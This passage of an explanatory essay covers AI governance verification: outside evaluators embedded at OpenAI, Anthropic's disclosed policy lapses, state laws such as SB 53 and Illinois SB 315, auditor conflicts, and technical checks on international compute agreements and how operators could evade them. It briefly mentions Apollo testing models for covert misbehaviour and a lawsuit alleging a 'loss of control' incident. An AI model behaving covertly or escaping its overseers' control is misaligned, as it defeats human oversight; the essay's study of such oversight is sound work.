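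Mowshowitz's verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) seems the fairest. He welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The programme probably falls between levels 1 and 2 on the scale that Brundage's group proposes. The assessors see a lot of private technical material, but none is assigned to check budgets, board decisions or who can overrule the safety staff.

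Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a term worth copying. If OpenAI refuses Apollo's request for important records, readers can at least learn about the restriction and trust the findings less.

### Reviews and reports from inside

An outsider on a four-month visit depends heavily on what insiders have already noticed. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the review was to cover procedure, not the quality of the tests. This check is narrow, but it covers whether the organisation does what its own document requires, which outside tests of models leave out.

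When it released that version, Anthropic also disclosed where it had fallen short in the policy's first year. One lapse was the round of tests that finished three days late. There were three others:

- It had replaced some of the tests of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy that named the original ones.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
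- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale before the next round.

The late tests attracted the most attention because a missed deadline is easy to understand. The missing techniques were potentially more serious. A model that gets one attempt without reasoning may fail a task it would manage on the tenth attempt with reasoning, and the company would then underestimate the danger. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but no outsider had the evidence to dispute this or to check for other lapses.

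Employees are the most likely to know about a breach. Under the 2024 policy, they could report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option could be the most valuable, because an engineer who notices something odd often doesn't know whether it breaks a rule and may not want to accuse anybody.

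A reporting channel only works if employees believe they can use it safely. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away equity that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. The Safety Index calls Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

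Anthropic's reporting channels handle breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the company is weakening the policy itself has no breach to report.

### What state laws add

Legislation can make it a violation not to disclose safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights, the area in which eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company may redact details that would help someone steal the weights, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

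The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the company follows its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A researcher who scores companies from their own documents therefore has slightly more reason to believe those documents.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief directors every quarter. Anthropic could previously change its own reporting channels whenever it liked, but they must now meet these requirements.

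California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

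Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Companies can abandon the Accord's audit on their own, but to end this one they would have to persuade the Illinois legislature to repeal it, or Congress or a court to override it.

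A state can also investigate. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The court has not ruled on the allegation. A lawsuit usually lets a state demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and the company can't restrict the state to a list of approved witnesses.

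### Are there enough independent auditors?

The Accord sets no standards for its auditors, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, as Avani Desai warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and would profit from stricter rules on auditors' qualifications, but her point is correct.

Developers pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Accounting has the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. No such board inspects AI auditors, though Brundage's group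 recommends one. The group also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry.

Auditors can have subtler conflicts of interest than a fee. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews. Apollo worked with OpenAI to stress-test its training against covert misbehaviour, and will now examine whether OpenAI's models still misbehave. That experience makes Apollo better at the job but a little less detached from the result. Goodfire has the opposite problem, since Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Readers of their reports should know about both connections, though neither proves bias.

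Expertise is scarce as well. Technical evaluators know how models behave, and accountants and security assessors know how to test controls and records. An audit of a whole company needs both kinds of expertise, and Desai warns that neither qualifies someone to assess everything. Some people and groups also work on several of these projects. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the 2023 pledge scores and the auditing proposal, and Robert Trager helped write the proposal and graded companies for the Safety Index. METR is working inside OpenAI, has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, and publishes the list of Seoul frameworks.

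Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or 24 person-months, and covers one subject at one company. As a rough estimate, one such project a year at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 144 person-months, or twelve specialists working full time. There are surely twelve such people, but auditing the whole of each company might take five teams of that size, for security, biological risks, governance and so on, or 60 specialists in total. They would need to understand the newest models but not work for the companies that build them, which pay better.

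Auditors who are short of staff may turn to AI. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. Better models may reduce these errors, but it will still be awkward to use a developer's own model to audit that developer. An auditor could lessen this problem by running a competitor's model over the same records.

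### Has anyone been named under the Accord?

The National Law Review noted that the Accord names no auditor. The White House statement of 3 December, which CNA quotes on the deadline for hiring one, does not name one either. OpenAI has come closest to naming its own. In its November announcement, it described the four assessors' work as supporting its commitments under the Accord.

That reading of a loosely worded promise is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI describes the four organisations' tasks as mainly alignment and monitoring, so somebody else would have to check the Accord's controls against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI has also not said which of the four, if any, will report to the independent board committee that the Accord calls for.

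The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December but did not agree to announce them. A signatory could meet the deadline with a confidential contract, and the public would not learn the auditor's name or what the auditor had agreed to leave out.

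## Verifying promises made by states

A company can give an auditor access by signing a contract. When a state promises to limit AI training, the party that wants proof may be a rival government, which must assume the state could spend billions of dollars on cheating. The rival also needs evidence about private companies that never signed the agreement.

Two reports describe how a government could get this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from RAND and draws on 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security and chip hardware. Both conclude that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work,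 but engineers still have to develop much of the technology.

### What an inspector has to find out

The verifying state needs to know where the other state's advanced AI chips are, who runs them, what they compute, and whether the government could stop a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues cover the location and use of chips with four checks:

1. The AI work that operators declare took place as they describe it.
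2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

Who runs the chips matters because a violation in a rented data centre could be the fault of the customer, the owner or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. If they fail to report one they should have noticed, other states could treat them as accomplices.

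The four checks don't cover enforcement, so a government's power to stop a run needs separate evidence. For the other questions, some methods are much closer to use than others:

| Method | What it can show | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Partly: the tools exist, but no complete register does |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes, if the host state agrees |
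| Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nearly, but not yet secure against a determined state |
| Records of computation | Whether declared training took place | No: both sides would need a computing site they trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether chips do undeclared work | No: only laboratory tests and designs exist |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip ran | No, not against a determined state |
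| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that enough people know about | Yes |
| National intelligence | Large sites, purchases and plans | Yes |

### Tracking the chips

In a chip register, data centre operators list each chip's owner and location and report every sale. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips are easier to register than existing ones, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

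Millions of chips are already in use, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If a million chips have no identifiable owner, they could fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

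A register based on sales records can also list chips in the wrong country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Inspectors can check a chip register by comparing it with the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. Cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to move chips between visits. These measures need little new technology and have a precedent in arms control. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left its gates. The obstacle is that no treaty yet lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres.

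A chip could also prove its rough location remotely. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers at CSET compared delay measurements with other methods, such as video inspections and satellite positioning, and found that only delay measurements and physical inspections met their standards. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in over 10 million simulated scenarios.

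In 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require similar location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips made by Chinese companies. It would need better protection for the chips' keys, because anyone who extracts a chip's key can make another machine answer in that chip's place.

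### Hidden data centres

A state could leave an entire data centre off its register, though satellites can find large ones by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. In one small test, a program that searches satellite images found all the data centres above that size and none below it. A site with 1,000 chips needs the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a state actively conceals a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected.

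Both verification reports describe ways to check compliance without relying on finding data centres. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues add that a state would need other people's help to hide a data centre. To put one under water, for example, it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done so, and an employee could reveal the project.

Tracking chips from the factory does little to find those already missing, so the first inventory matters most. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The inspectors used old operating records from the country's enrichment plant to help work out how much weapons-grade uranium it had made. Old purchase and electricity records could help inspectors estimate how many chips a country has.

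### Counting operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An operator declares that it used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 30 days. It also declares 40% utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips achieved. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

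10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

An inspector can check some of these numbers much better than others:

| Declared number | Independent check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Serial numbers of a random sample | High |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | Maker's specifications and a speed test | High, if the inspector knows how precise the calculations were |
| 30 days | Electricity records and cameras | High for when the chips ran, not for what they did |
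| 40% utilisation | Power readings and the operator's logs | Low |

Whether the run is legal depends on utilisation, the least certain number in the calculation. The run breaks the limit at 40% utilisation but is legal at 35%, where it comes to 0.91 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's logs can establish only that the run used at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the chips' output at full speed.

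Even an honest operator may declare fewer operations than its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart explain that an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could use the extra operations for a secret run and claim they were repeated calculations.

The limit also determines how often inspectors have to check. At 40% utilisation, this cluster reaches 10²⁴ operations in about three days, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁷ in eight years. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

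### Checking what the chips did

A developer could let others check a training run by keeping its code, its data and regular copies of the unfinished model. An inspector would then pick random segments of the run, rerun them on other machines and see whether the results match. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take one to five years to develop. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still classed such proofs of training as needing research and development.

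A successful re-run shows that the declared work was real, but the chips may have done other work as well. The inspector therefore has to add up the chip time used by all the verified work and show that too little remains for a violation.

One way to rule out large training runs is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. A group of 128 chips with slow outside connections could therefore serve customers but not join a large run. Scher and Thiergart thought that operators could set up these limits within a year using existing equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such limits. But newer training methods may get around them. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models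 with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The most visible progress in 2026 was in sensors outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other workloads with 97% accuracy.

Scher and Thiergart proposed recording a chip's power use during approved work and later flagging power use that looked different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording the approved work, the monitor could miss later training. The inspector would need to see the code during the recording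 to prevent this.

Both experiments used a single chip, and a data centre would be much harder to monitor. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster produced false alarms that often, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day.

Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed view, for example by signing a certificate of what each chip ran. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Meters that count operations inside the chip would take longer to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years before enough chips have them.

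### Protecting secrets

A state may refuse these checks because they could expose its companies' models or its military work. Scher and Thiergart accept that a model's code and weights could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

Like Baker and colleagues, they propose a small computing site that both sides trust. The inspecting state would supply and secure the machines, so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control everything that leaves the site, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". Nobody has built a site that the United States and China would both trust with their best models.

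*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for network traffic. The proposed device would turn everything that enters or leaves a data centre into hashes, short digital fingerprints that don't reveal the content. The inspector could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data for checking at a secure site. The operator could watch every hash go out, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. If an operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't prevent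 the run itself.

Until such tools exist, states have to choose between giving inspectors intrusive access and accepting weaker assurance that others are keeping their promises. Inspectors learn far less from counting chips than from reading code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so a register of data centres should be acceptable to states that want an agreement.

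### People and intelligence agencies

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Agreed limits on what inspectors can ask would protect unrelated secrets.

These methods work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance that at least one would report it is about 95%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. A state could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and AI agents may soon let such a team do work that once took hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues expect people will still build data centres and run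 organisations, and they also suggest requiring developers to train AI agents to report violations.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other countries may not believe a government that can't reveal its sources. They have reason for caution, since much of what the United States told the UN Security Council in 2003 about Iraq's weapons was wrong.

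### Combining methods

Suppose inspectors use power sensors, interviews and network records to look for secret training in known data centres. These methods catch a violation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. If the methods work independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the inspectors catch it with probability 0.79.

The methods may share a blind spot. For example, 30 of 100 violations might take place in a room that the operator left off its floor plan. The room would have no sensors or network taps, and inspectors wouldn't interview anyone who works there. The three methods could still catch 50, 40 and 30 of the 100 violations, but all of these would be among the other 70. If the methods are independent within that group, about five of the 70 escape detection. With the 30 in the hidden room, 35 escape, so the chance of detection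 falls to 0.65. If the weaker methods catch only violations that the sensors also catch, the chance falls to 0.50.

A violator can also avoid known data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to get it caught. If inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system has about a 20% chance of catching a careful violator, however well it monitors known sites.

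### If training becomes more efficient

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the requirement halved every year, a model that once took 10,000 chips a month to build would take 1,250 after three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. The limit would also have to fall, which would bring many more companies under inspection.

Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement could permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before others can build equivalent models. Governments that need more time could also restrict chip production and perhaps expensive experiments with new algorithms. A delay of a few years could still be valuable if governments use it to prepare.

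### Whether a government can stop a run

A state may detect a forbidden training run in another country within days and then learn that the government there cannot stop it. To stop a run, a government needs a law that lets it give the order, an official who can act quickly, and a company that obeys. The United States still lacks such a law.

Under some proposals, chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a licence, so a regulator could halt a run by withholding the licence. Ansari rates this as technically undeveloped, and as politically speculative because few states would let outsiders switch off their computers. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse.

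Older treaties test a government's control over companies through laws and inspections. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. Plant operators, some of them private companies, measure their material and keep records. A national authority reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors take their own measurements. For each plant they calculate:

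material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agreement requires the IAEA to consider how well the state's accounting system works when deciding how much to inspect. The IAEA checks whether the system is independent of the plant operators, whether reports arrive promptly, and whether they match the inspectors' measurements. A state with poor oversight of its plants can therefore expect more inspections. Chip accounting could work the same way, with verified chip-hours in place of kilograms of nuclear material.

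Nuclear accounting also has large margins of error. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977. Later calculations reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, still more than the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Accounts cover only what a state declares. Until 1991, inspectors regularly confirmed Iraq's declared material while the country ran a secret weapons programme.

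The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tests a government's control over companies more directly. Each member must make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law and appoint a national authority to deal with inspectors and industry. International inspectors visit private chemical plants, usually with no more than five days' notice. The government has to give them access within that time, even if the owner objects.

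The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out until October 1998, and inspections of American companies began only in 2000. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Under the convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member state, but none had done so by 2025. States may be just as reluctant to demand one under an AI treaty, so routine visits would probably matter more.

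Privately owned chemical plants are already subject to inspection, which weakens any objection from AI companies that data centres are private property. The paper proposing the draft treaty points out that governments already monitor many private businesses continuously. American inspectors, for example, work full-time in slaughterhouses and nuclear power stations.

Chemical inspections show that a government can get inspectors into a plant, but not that it can stop what happens inside. An AI treaty could test both abilities before its limits take effect, using a rehearsed training halt like the one for companies. Foreign inspectors would choose a privately owned data centre, and the host government would have to get them inside and order the halt within a day. If the government first needed its legislature's permission, the other side would learn this before limiting its own developers.
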